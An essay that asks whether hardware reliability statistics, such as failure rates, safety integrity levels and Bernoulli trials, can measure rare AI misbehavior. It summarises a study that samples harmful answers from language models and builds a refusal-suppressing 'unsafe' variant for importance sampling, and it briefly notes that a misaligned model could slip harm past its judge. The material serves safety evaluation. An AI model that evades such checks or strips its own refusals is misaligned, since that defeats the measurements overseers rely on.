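# Hardware failure rates and rare AI misbehavior: does the same probability reasoning apply?

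## What a hardware failure rate means and what it assumes

Reliability engineers estimate how often equipment fails and design systems so that failures do little harm. Their basic measure is the failure rate, written λ, which is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time, usually per hour. The maker of a pressure sensor may claim one dangerous failure in a million hours. Airliner designers aim for one in a billion hours for any fault that could destroy the aircraft. Engineers use these rates to compare designs, decide how many backups a system needs and tell regulators how much risk remains.

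The same kind of claim would be useful for AI models. Misbehavior here means any model output or action that the developer has defined as unacceptable, such as helping with a weapon or deleting files that nobody asked the model to touch. Misbehavior may be very rare, but a model that misbehaves once in a million requests still misbehaves ten times a day if it receives ten million requests a day, so both the rate and the evidence for it matter. Whether hardware failure calculations can provide that rate depends on their assumptions, few of which appear on a data sheet.

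### The rate and the survival curve

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes many of the world's electrical standards, gives the exact definition in Electropedia's *failure rate* (2017), an entry in its online vocabulary. Take a unit that still works at time t. Find the probability that it fails within the next short interval Δt, divide by the length of the interval, and let the interval shrink towards zero. With R(t) for the probability that a new unit survives to time t, this is

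λ(t) = lim [R(t) − R(t + Δt)] / [Δt × R(t)], as Δt → 0.

Dividing by R(t) restricts the count to units that have survived to time t. In general, λ changes with age, as human death rates do, and Electropedia lists "force of mortality" as another name for λ.

Most safety calculations add a simplification: the rate stays the same at every age. The surviving population then shrinks by the same fraction in every hour, dR/dt = −λR, and the solution is

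R(t) = exp(−λt).

At a constant failure rate of λ = 10^-6 per hour, a unit has a probability of exp(−0.00876), or 99.1%, of surviving a year of operation (8,760 hours). The mean time to failure is 1/λ, which is a million hours, or 114 years. A constant rate means that a unit still working after five years is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Real sensors age, so the 114-year figure reflects only the failure rate before ageing sets in and doesn't mean that a sensor will last a century.

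Electronic parts fail so rarely that their makers measure failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), the number of failures per billion hours of cumulative operation. A rate of 10^-6 per hour is 1,000 FIT. *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates per IEC 62380*, a Texas Instruments white paper by Rajaram, gives the example of an operational amplifier with a reference value of 12 FIT at a chip temperature of 55°C. A rate of 12 FIT corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 9,500 years.

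### How engineers obtain a rate

Engineers estimate low failure rates by running many units at once and adding up the hours. If 10,000 units with a failure rate of λ = 10^-6 per hour run for 1,000 hours each, they accumulate 10^7 unit-hours, and the expected number of failures is 10^7 × 10^-6 = 10. When failures arrive independently at a constant rate, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, and about 97 in 100 such tests would end with between 4 and 17 failures. Conversely, an engineer who observes 10 failures in this test can place the true rate between roughly 0.5 and 1.8 × 10^-6 per hour with 95% confidence, which is precise enough for most purposes.

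A hardware failure rate depends on pooling operating time across units. This treats 10,000 units running for six weeks as equivalent to one unit running for eleven centuries.

Often the trial ends with no failures, and that result carries information too. The probability of seeing none in T total hours is exp(−λT). Set this equal to 5% and solve for λ:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

If the true rate were 3/T or higher, at least 95 such trials in 100 would have produced a failure. So T unit-hours without failure support the claim that λ is below about 3/T at 95% confidence. Supporting a bound of 10^-6 per hour takes three million unit-hours, which the 10,000 units accumulate in 300 hours. A bound of 10^-9 per hour takes three billion unit-hours. The same 10,000 units would have to run continuously for 34 years, and if even one failed in that time, those hours would no longer be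 enough to support the bound. For systems that are used only occasionally, n uses without failure similarly support a failure probability below about 3/n per use.

Chipmakers seldom derive a rate from a plain trial of this kind. Rajaram describes three approaches. Laboratories can run accelerated life tests at high temperature, but these capture only failures of the silicon and miss those that arise between silicon and package. Companies can count field returns, but a new product has none, and many customers never send the broken part back. The third approach, which Texas Instruments uses, is to look up a reference rate in a handbook for the type of component and number of transistors, then multiply it by factors for temperature, voltage, current and share of time under stress. Different handbooks give different rates for the same chip because they are based on different assumptions about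 how chips fail. Rajaram advises picking one method, keeping to it, and stating the usage profile and confidence level. A FIT value therefore applies only to a part used under the stated conditions.

### Failure on demand, and the integrity levels of IEC 61508

Some equipment works all the time, like the controller that keeps a motor below a safe speed. But a shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stand open for years until pressure rises and it has to close. For equipment that only has to act occasionally, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails on a single occasion when it is needed.

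IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, uses both measures. It counts only dangerous failures, those that can leave the plant or machine in a hazardous state. A valve that closes unnecessarily is not counted, because it interrupts production but harms nobody. For functions that operate continuously, the standard sets an average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, which engineers still abbreviate as PFH although the standard has dropped the word "probability" from the name. For a constant-rate process this frequency is λ, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* shows.

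For waiting functions, the standard specifies a probability of failure averaged over time, because a valve can seize unnoticed and stay seized until the next test. The probability that it has seized is near zero right after a test and climbs until the next one. If undetected dangerous failures occur at a rate λ and tests are an interval τ apart, the average is about λτ/2. For a valve with λ = 10^-6 per hour, that is 0.0044 with one test a year and 0.0004 with monthly tests.

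Averaging unavailability this way suits hardware that stays out of service after it breaks, but it is poorly suited to software. A program that restarts cleanly between calls is never out of service, so its average unavailability is zero, no matter what share of its calls produce wrong and dangerous outputs. For software and AI models, the term is useful only in its plainer sense, the chance of failure per call.

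The standard sorts requirements into four safety integrity levels (SIL).

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000. A year has 8,760 hours, which is close to that factor, so a function with about one demand a year falls in the same row by either measure. Under the standard, a risk assessment determines which level a given function needs.

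The lowest values in the table, 10^-5 per demand and 10^-9 per hour, are the best anyone may claim for a single system under this standard, however good its design. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010) explains in its introduction that these values represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, and that simple ones may do better. The limit therefore reflects the committee's judgement about the state of the art. For ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, Rajaram gives the random-failure target at the strictest level as 10 FIT, or 10^-8 per hour.

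### Where the aviation figure comes from

The best-known failure rate in engineering, 10^-9 per flight hour, has a different origin. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes it in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s the British authority that certified Concorde put the frequency of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, which gave a ceiling of 10^-7 per hour for all such faults together. Checking that total directly proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred different failure conditions that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the ceiling: 10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9.

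The figure is thus a maximum allowed rate, derived from two round estimates and one assumption. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe. It is the lowest of a series of limits that get stricter as the consequences get worse. Faults that cause serious or fatal injury to a few people must stay on the order of 10^-7 or below, and faults that significantly reduce safety margins must stay on the order of 10^-5 or below.

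Engineers can show a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour without three billion hours of testing by combining the probabilities of separate failures. The FAA does not accept that a single fault may destroy an aircraft, almost regardless of how unlikely the fault is, so a catastrophe normally requires several faults together. Suppose two independent channels control a surface and each fails at 3 × 10^-5 per hour. The probability that both fail within the same one-hour flight is the product, 9 × 10^-10. Supporting a rate of 3 × 10^-5 per hour takes only 100,000 failure-free hours, so assuming independence reduces the required testing by a factor of 30,000.

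Multiplying the two channels' failure rates gives the joint failure rate only if the channels fail independently. If one in a hundred failures of the first channel also disables the second, for example because they share a power supply, both fail together at a rate of 3 × 10^-7 per hour, more than 300 times the rate calculated by multiplication. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail because of one shared cause. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Even a calculated rate of 10^-9 per hour does not satisfy the FAA if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

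### Random and systematic failures

All these numbers cover only some kinds of failure. IEC 61508 divides failures into two classes, and *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes both definitions. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from one or more degradation mechanisms in the hardware, such as a solder joint cracking or an insulating layer breaking down. A systematic failure relates "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can remove it. Every failure that is not a random hardware failure counts as systematic, including all software failures. Ladkin warns that "random" has a narrower meaning here than in statistics, and means that "your kit breaks".

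Rajaram's example of a systematic fault is a car whose specification calls for square wheels. Every car of that model has the fault and cannot roll. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists less obvious examples, such as a gas detector with its protective cover left on and a valve installed in the wrong direction. In their account, someone makes a mistake that stays in the system unnoticed until a later condition triggers a failure. The failure then recurs whenever the condition recurs, until someone corrects the mistake.

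The standards quantify random hardware failures because degradation is regular over a large population. Components degrade through many mechanisms at different speeds, and manufacturing tolerances spread the failure times further. According to the notes to the IEC definition, equipment with many components therefore fails at predictable rates but unpredictable times, while systematic failures cannot be accurately quantified with statistics because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper by the functional safety consultancy exida, recounts that the committee also saw no sense in counting systematic faults in a forecast, because it assumed that a design change would fix them for good.

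The standards instead require careful development, with stricter requirements when more is at stake. Developers must review requirements, have designs checked independently, and trace tests back to requirements. The FAA observes that designers could once find their mistakes in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. Complex systems have too many states for that, so the FAA accepts disciplined development instead. The relevant document for aircraft software is currently DO-178C, which does not assign software a failure rate. ISO 26262 makes the same division for cars.

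IEC states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", yet it allows a developer who has met all the requirements for a level to claim the target rate for the whole function. The rate on the certificate therefore covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures, though measurement or calculation supports it only for the random ones.

### Five assumptions, and how well hardware meets them

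The calculations above rest on five assumptions. A failure rate for an AI model would require each assumption to hold or have a substitute.

1. The units are similar. Hours on one unit count as evidence about another.
2. Failures are independent. The failure of one unit, or the outcome of one trial, does not change the probability of failure of another.
3. Conditions are stable. The probabilities that govern failure stay the same while engineers gather the evidence and while others rely on the claim, a property that statisticians call stationarity.
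4. The unit of exposure is meaningful. Risk accumulates in proportion to whatever the denominator counts, be it hours, flights or demands.
5. The data suffice. Engineers have enough operation or testing behind them to estimate a rate as low as the one they claim.

Hardware meets none of these exactly. The failure rate of a population of chips, plotted against their age, follows a bathtub-shaped curve. It starts high, drops quickly, stays flat for years and rises again at the end. The early failures come mainly from manufacturing defects that inspection missed. The rate falls as these weak units fail and leave the population, which means that the units were never quite similar. The steep rise at the end comes from wear. The formula exp(−λt) applies only to the flat part. Even there, the constancy is partly a convention. Electropedia's *constant failure rate period* (2015) defines that period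 as the interval in which the rate "is considered to be constant".

To limit early and late failures, engineers run new chips under stress in the factory so that the weak ones fail before sale, and they replace parts before wear sets in. Rajaram reports that where the failure rate still changes over time, analysts substitute a pessimistic constant rate, because the safety standards support calculations only with constant rates.

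Shared causes of failure are common, and the FAA's guidance lists many of them, including loss of power, contamination by fluids, a faulty sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in design or maintenance. Two channels with the same design mistake will fail together when the triggering condition reaches both. Separate wiring and power supplies help protect against fire and leaks, but not against a design mistake in both channels.

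A failure rate also depends on the unit of exposure. The IEC vocabulary allows distance or cycles of operation in place of time. A typical car's motor controller runs for about 500 hours a year, so the same number of failures gives a rate 17 times as high per operating hour as per calendar hour. In aviation, averaging over a ten-hour flight could make a fault that matters only during landing look harmless, so the FAA requires such a fault to meet its target per flight.

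Lundteigen and Rausand find that users often see higher failure rates than manufacturers suggest. Manufacturers count random failures during the flat part of the curve, while users also see failures from worn-out parts, faulty installation and design mistakes that nobody properly corrected. Classification can also distort the rate. At some sites, exida reports, analysts classify most failures as systematic and so leave them out, even though the safety device failed. Its answer is to count every failure. The FAA concedes that component data are rarely precise and tolerates a factor of three around 10^-9.

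The boundary between random and systematic failures is not sharp. In *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices points out that almost any "random" failure, examined closely, can be traced to a design choice, because the chip would have survived with a wider track or denser metal at that spot. He reaches no firm rule for telling the two classes apart, and suggests that the distinction may not matter in practice because the standard has measures for both.

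It would therefore be unfair to require AI models to meet the five assumptions perfectly, since hardware doesn't either. But for most departures from the assumptions, hardware engineers have a remedy and some idea of how large the departures are. Where they don't, the aviation rules do not require a number. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to quantify flight crew errors and asks for a qualitative assessment of the crew's task instead. A safety analysis must consider external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of these events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts.

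## Whether a systematic failure can have a probability

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, stay the same after training ends. They don't wear out as hardware does, and every copy of the file holds identical values. If a model helps one user write a fraudulent email and refuses to help another, either the two requests differed or the software happened to pick different words. Under IEC 61508, such a failure is systematic because its cause lies in the design.

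The IEC holds that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. If that is right, a rate of AI misbehavior is meaningless, however many tests a developer runs. Software engineers have disputed this since the 1970s, and their arguments show fairly precisely when such a probability makes sense.

### Three sources of chance

Chance can enter a model's behavior in three places. One is the input, which consists of the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. Nobody knows which input will arrive next, and perhaps one in a million contains whatever triggers a particular failure.

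Another source of randomness is the choice of output. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The serving software draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. A temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

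Physical faults in the computer are the remaining source. A flipped bit in memory is a random hardware failure, so the usual calculations apply to it unchanged. Bit flips probably contribute little to misbehavior, since a corrupted computation is far more likely to produce a crash or gibberish than a fluent answer to a forbidden request.

In practice, greedy decoding does not always give the same output for the same input, because a server that processes many users' requests together may round its arithmetic differently from one batch to the next. Conventional programs can be inconsistent too. Littlewood (2000) noted in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers often struggle to reproduce software failures, because the failures can depend on what other programs on the same computer were doing.

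For a given input x, let p(x) be the probability that the model misbehaves on x, with the chance coming only from the draw of the output:

p(x) = sum of P(y | x) over all outputs y that count as misbehavior.

Under greedy decoding, each input has one output, so p(x) is either 0 or 1. At temperature 1, p(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but in principle it is never exactly 0, because the last step of the model's computation gives every token a probability above zero.

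### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Most safety tests look at one answer to each of many prompts, which reveals little about p(x) when p(x) is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead had five open models with safety training answer each prompt 10,000 times at temperature 1. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals. A separate judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the team counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

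| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to about five of 313 requests, but under repeated sampling it eventually gave one to nearly three quarters of them. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request and less safe after about 1,000.

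For a request with p(x) = 10^-4, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples is 1 − (1 − 10^-4)^10,000, or about 63%. A test with a single sample would miss the problem 9,999 times in 10,000. But if 10,000 people a day sent that request, the operator would get one harmful answer a day on average.

Errors by the judge could inflate these counts. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even from a model that never misbehaved. But the judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if false alarms fall evenly across requests, it wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 answers. That rate is too low to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge errs more often on Llama's answers.

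Ten thousand samples per prompt are too expensive for routine use, and at p(x) = 10^-6 they would usually contain no failure at all. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, an established method for estimating rare events. They construct an unsafe version of the model that misbehaves often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. The construction adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which pushes the model away from refusing. Each harmful answer then counts as the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one:

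p(x) ≈ (1/k) × sum of h(y) × P_original(y | x) / P_unsafe(y | x) over k sampled answers,

where h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 500 samples contain 250 harmful answers that count 1/5,000 each. They add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 10^-4. With 500 ordinary samples from the original model, the chance of seeing no harmful answer at all would have been 95%.

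In practice the ratios vary from answer to answer, and the estimate becomes noisy if the unsafe version misbehaves in ways that the original hardly ever would. To keep the two versions similar, the team mixes the unsafe version with the original, or has the unsafe version write only the opening tokens before the original takes over. The team chooses the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests. With these settings, the estimates match those from plain sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked on two milder faults, flattery and invented facts, each measured on 20 harmless but leading questions.

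The team could compare the two methods only on requests where plain sampling had found a harmful answer, so it excluded requests with none in 10,000 samples. Estimates far below 10^-4 therefore have no direct check. The paper reports one estimate of 5 × 10^-12, which plain sampling could confirm only with roughly a trillion answers.

Small changes of wording changed p(x) greatly. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated p(x) of 1.3 × 10^-7 on the original wording and 0.28 on the most harmful paraphrase, about two million times as high. A typical paraphrase changes p(x) much less than the worst of 25, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that the team calls an estimate for a single prompt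 a poor guide to behavior in deployment.

Estimates for many prompts do better. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose p(x) is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The team estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But both parts were random draws from the same pool, so paraphrases of the same request could appear in both. The predictions were therefore tested in the favorable case, where new prompts resemble the ones already tested.

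All of this concerns single questions to fairly small models that do not reason before they answer. Frontier models may have a much lower p(x), but they also sample their outputs from a probability distribution, so the same effect exists for them at some level.

### Whether sampling makes a model like hardware

Sampling makes a model's failures more like random hardware failures. A systematic failure recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur, but a prompt with p(x) = 10^-4 may produce a harmful answer today and refusals for months afterwards. Someone who saw only the outcomes could not tell that prompt from a relay that sticks once in 10,000 operations. Repeated runs of one prompt meet the assumptions of independence and stationarity better than the relay does, because each run starts from the same state, the draws are independent, and no part ages between them.

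The relay sticks because its contacts have degraded, so replacing it makes failure less likely. The model's 10^-4 probability is determined by its weights, so a fresh copy has the same probability. The operator can also remove the model's randomness by setting the temperature to 0, but can't switch off corrosion in a relay. At temperature 0, every p(x) becomes 0 or 1, and the remaining failures are systematic in the traditional sense, like the five requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully under greedy decoding.

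Serving software usually computes the random numbers used in sampling from a starting value, the seed. If the seed is counted as part of the input, the model is a deterministic program again, and p(x) is the share of seeds that lead to misbehavior. Sampling therefore adds an unknown input, but the failure is still systematic.

A resistor under stated conditions has one failure rate, while a language model has a separate failure probability p(x) for every prompt x, and published estimates range from 10^-12 to almost one half. A single number for the whole model makes sense only if the arrival of inputs counts as a random process, and software engineers dispute whether it does.

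### Deterministic programs in an unpredictable world

Nick Tudor, a British consultant on safety-critical software, argued against giving systematic failures a probability in a March 2015 post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He said that a program always gives the same output for the same input. The world around it may be random, but the program is not, so he concluded that it has no reliability and either works in its context of use or doesn't.

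His opponent was Bev Littlewood of City University London, who had worked on software reliability since 1973. Littlewood answered in a 2000 paper that the word "systematic" describes only how a fault becomes a failure, not when. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive. The times of failure are therefore uncertain, and probability is the tool for reasoning about them, as it is for hardware.

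Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered Tudor the compromise of speaking of "the reliability of software in its environment", or of the reliability of the software and its environment as a pair. Tudor had already agreed that the environment is random, so Littlewood could concede his point about the program and still keep the probability. But the probability then applies only to a particular environment. The reliability of an operating system can differ greatly from one site to another, and Littlewood's earlier paper warned that engineers could not test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in a different one.

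Hardware engineers have come to a similar view of design faults. Schäbe's *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025) considers a device that cannot withstand a low temperature within its specified range. The device fails at a random time because the cold arrives at a random time. Schäbe adds that a change of conditions can alter the probabilities, as a heavier load does for a mechanical part, or leave no probability at all, as when a hacker attacks the system.

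### The conditions for a Bernoulli process

The simplest model of this kind is the Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that all have the same probability of failure. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin 2017) shows how a deterministic program can produce one. It uses an urn with one ball for every run in the program's history. Each ball is labeled with that run's input and is white if the program handled the input correctly, black if it did not. A ball never changes color, because the program always treats the same input the same way. If 3 balls in 10,000 are black, and each ball is drawn at random and put back before the next draw, every draw has a probability of 3 × 10^-4 of coming up black.

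The probability of failure can be constant even if some inputs are more dangerous than others, as long as the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. When a model samples its outputs, each input x leads to failure with probability p(x), and the overall probability of failure is the average of p(x) over that distribution. For programs with random steps, Ladkin proposes splitting the program at each such step and following every branch, but he warns that there may be too many branches to handle. There certainly would be for a model that draws a thousand tokens. But a tester who only counts good and bad outcomes doesn't need to list the branches, and treating the seed as an input avoids the split altogether.

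Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, and his urn chapter between them give the conditions that a tester must meet:

1. Each trial has a defined starting state, a trigger and a definite end, and its outcome is either success or failure.
2. Every trial begins from the same starting state.
3. The inputs come from the same distribution each time, and that distribution matches the use in question.
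4. The outcome of a trial does not depend on earlier trials.
5. The tester notices every failure.

Ladkin compares a tester who breaks the last condition to a blind person who draws balls from an urn and reports each one as black or white at random. About half the reports would be "black" even if the urn held only white balls.

### Five counterexamples and the replies to them

Tudor returned to the subject with Dewi Daniels, another software safety consultant. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) accept that a run of a program either succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability of success is the same on every run. They give five examples.

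For example, a program might add one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The counter starts at zero and can go up to 65,535. On the next run it wraps round to zero, and the program gives a wrong result. After 65,535 runs without failure, the 3/n rule puts the failure probability below 4.6 × 10^-5 at 95% confidence, but the actual probability of failure on the next run is 1.

Ladkin replies that these runs were never Bernoulli trials, since each began in a state left by the previous one. Programmers know this problem and clear the memory before each calculation, so the counter always starts at zero. This answers the example only if the program in service also starts with a clear memory. If the tester resets the program between trials but the customer leaves it running for years, the trials meet all the conditions for Bernoulli trials but don't represent how the customer uses the program.

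In the leap-year example, a program that cannot handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs correctly for 35,040 hours through 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. Ladkin points out that the date is an input, and that all future dates lie outside the observed range. No statistical method supports confidence about inputs of a kind that never occurred in testing. A tester who set the clock to random dates from a four-year cycle would have had a 95% chance of hitting 29 February within about 4,400 trials.

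He concedes that developers may not know what their program's inputs are, which is a harder problem. In one trial, researchers jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea to see how a ship would cope. Among other effects, the ship's radar stopped working. The radar's maker told the researchers that the radar did not use those signals, but one small component took its timing from them.

Daniels and Tudor also observe that defects cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no defects, and the rest had them all. Ladkin sees no bearing on the Bernoulli process, and he is right about the number of failures, because the inputs that cause failures can be similar to one another without changing how often failures occur. Clustering matters after a failure, when the developer can use it to decide where to look for more defects.

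Their next example is hidden modes, such as the flight simulator in Excel 97 that opened after a long and unlikely series of keystrokes. An attacker may plant a similar trigger that stays inactive for years. Ladkin answers that if the trigger occurs by chance in normal use, the failures it causes are already part of the probability. If it does not occur by chance, he agrees that the modelling becomes difficult. For AI models, this difficulty arises whenever a user deliberately searches for a prompt that triggers misbehavior.

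The last example compares a million copies that run for one hour each with one copy that runs for a million hours, which are statistically equivalent. Daniels and Tudor object that a million one-hour runs give no confidence that the program will run through its second hour without failing. Ladkin rephrases the comparison as one trial on each of a million copies against a million trials on one copy, and finds no relevant difference. That is correct if the program is reset before every trial, but the objection was about a long uninterrupted run, which his rephrasing removes. He grants that hours are the wrong unit for a Bernoulli process, since three hours of operation may contain no trials or 500, and he refers such cases to continuous-time models, which also have to assume something about the second hour.

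### Sizewell B and the aviation standard

Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini also replied, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022). They object that Daniels and Tudor's paper confuses misuse of a method, the validity of a model and the adequacy of evidence. They class the leap-year case as misuse, calling it "a textbook mistake". Whether a program with memory fits a Bernoulli process is a question of validity. When it doesn't, engineers can use more general models, and Littlewood and Strigini had published a way to handle memory in 1997. Adequacy concerns how low a probability the available trials can support. They agree with Daniels and Tudor that no feasible amount of testing can show a failure rate as low as 10^-9 per hour before an aircraft enters service.

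They object to rejecting statistical testing in general on that basis, because many systems need far less reliability. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system is a computer that shuts down the reactor when temperature, pressure or another measurement leaves the safe range. The system's probability of failure on demand only had to be 10^-3 or lower, partly because a hard-wired secondary system backed it up.

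Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that the system went through 5,000 simulated demands in support of that claim. Bounding the probability of failure per demand at 10^-3 with 99% confidence requires about 4,600 demands without failure, since ln(100)/4,600 is about 10^-3. If the software had failed once, the engineers would have had to correct it and start again from zero.

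The protection system meets Ladkin's conditions unusually well. Operators reset it after each shutdown, so the software always starts in the same state. Real demands may be a year apart, so one is unlikely to influence another. Plant engineers have a list of the incidents that can cause a demand and estimates of how often each occurs. Failures are easy to recognize because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown.

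Even this covers only one of the device's two ways to fail. Ladkin notes that the other, a shutdown without cause, can happen at any moment and has no trigger to start a trial, so it needs a continuous-time model. An AI agent may likewise fail by complying with a harmful request or by doing something harmful that nobody asked for.

British nuclear practice still includes statistical testing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records a proposal, for a later reactor design, to run 5,000 tests on the actual equipment and potentially 50,000 on a simulator. If all 50,000 passed, they would support a failure probability no higher than 10^-4 at 99% confidence. Slides by EDF Energy (2024) still describe the method in the same terms, with independent tests drawn at random from a model of expected use and a checker that detects any failure.

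In aviation, by contrast, DO-178C assigns software no failure rate. RTCA, the American body that publishes it, also gave no guidance on predicting reliability, because current methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor rely on this passage, but it concerns predictions from development data, such as program structure and the rate at which developers find defects, and does not address trials of the finished program on representative inputs.

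The previous edition, DO-178B, was narrower, according to the text that appears in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to the same mailing list. It stated that the methods did not give confidence "at the level required for this purpose", but it still allowed applicants to propose a reliability model if they justified it. Littlewood reads this as an admission that the reliability of flight software could be measured, but that the result would fall far short of the target. On that reading, aviation's objection is that the evidence is inadequate, which leaves open whether software failures have probabilities.

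The IEC has doubts about quantifying systematic failures, but its standard IEC 61508 includes a table of how many failure-free demands or hours of operation support each safety integrity level for existing software. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should take a number from the table without checking the conditions.

Daniels and Tudor instead cite the record of DO-178B and its successor as evidence for careful development. In nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to these standards failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the record is impressive but reply that an argument from 30 years of experience is itself statistical, even if it gives no numbers. In 2015, Littlewood had used hundreds of millions of flight hours to estimate a rate of roughly 10^-8 failures per hour for critical systems on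 the Airbus A320 and similar aircraft. He could make that estimate only after the aircraft had flown those hours.

The record also excludes failures in which the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor themselves point out that the flight control software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 did what its requirements called for.

They propose better requirements and formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. (Tudor's company develops a tool for this.) Whatever its merits for flight software, this remedy is not available for language models, because nobody has written a specification precise enough for a proof that an answer is harmless. A developer who gives up statistical evidence therefore has little to replace it with. Ladkin describes a sensor maker with a similar problem. Its software has run for decades without a failure but predates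 IEC 61508, and the standard would nominally require the company to replace it with new code that has no track record.

### Which uses of AI meet the conditions

When a model has no stored memory, its output depends on the weights, the input and the seed, and nothing carries over from the previous request. Daniels and Tudor allow that a constant probability may be justified for a software interlock that consists of pure logic and keeps no state. A single model call is far more complicated than an interlock, but it keeps no state either. Daniels and Tudor's objection about changing state therefore doesn't apply to a model that screens messages, translates documents or answers isolated questions, and Littlewood and Ladkin are right that a probability of misbehavior per request makes sense.

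Tests may also sample from the wrong set of inputs. Operators often put the current date into the system prompt, so tests that all ran in October would miss a failure that occurs only on December dates, as in the leap-year problem. Testers can easily vary the date, but a model may also respond to features of its input that nobody has thought of. Ladkin holds that developers of safety-critical systems must know exactly what their system takes as input, which no developer of a language model can do. The best available substitute is to test on prompts from real traffic, since these include the unknown features.

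Detection is much less reliable than at Sizewell B. A human or automated judge must decide whether each answer is harmful. If the judge misses half of all misbehavior, n trials without an alarm support an upper bound of 6/n on the probability of misbehavior, instead of 3/n. A tester can measure the miss rate for known kinds of misbehavior but can hardly measure it for kinds that nobody recognizes. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behavior that the judge would miss.

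In a long conversation, the replies are no longer trials from a common starting state, because each input includes the earlier replies. A model that has gone along with one doubtful request may be more likely to go along with the next. The tester can avoid this problem by treating the whole conversation, from its empty start, as one trial that fails if any reply is unacceptable. Someone then has to play the user. Angell and colleagues formulate an extension of their method that uses a simulated user, but have not tested it.

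The objection about a million one-hour runs holds here. A million one-exchange conversations provide no evidence about the two-hundredth exchange of a long conversation. Ladkin's reply does not help, because it assumes a reset, and a conversation is not reset before its two-hundredth exchange.

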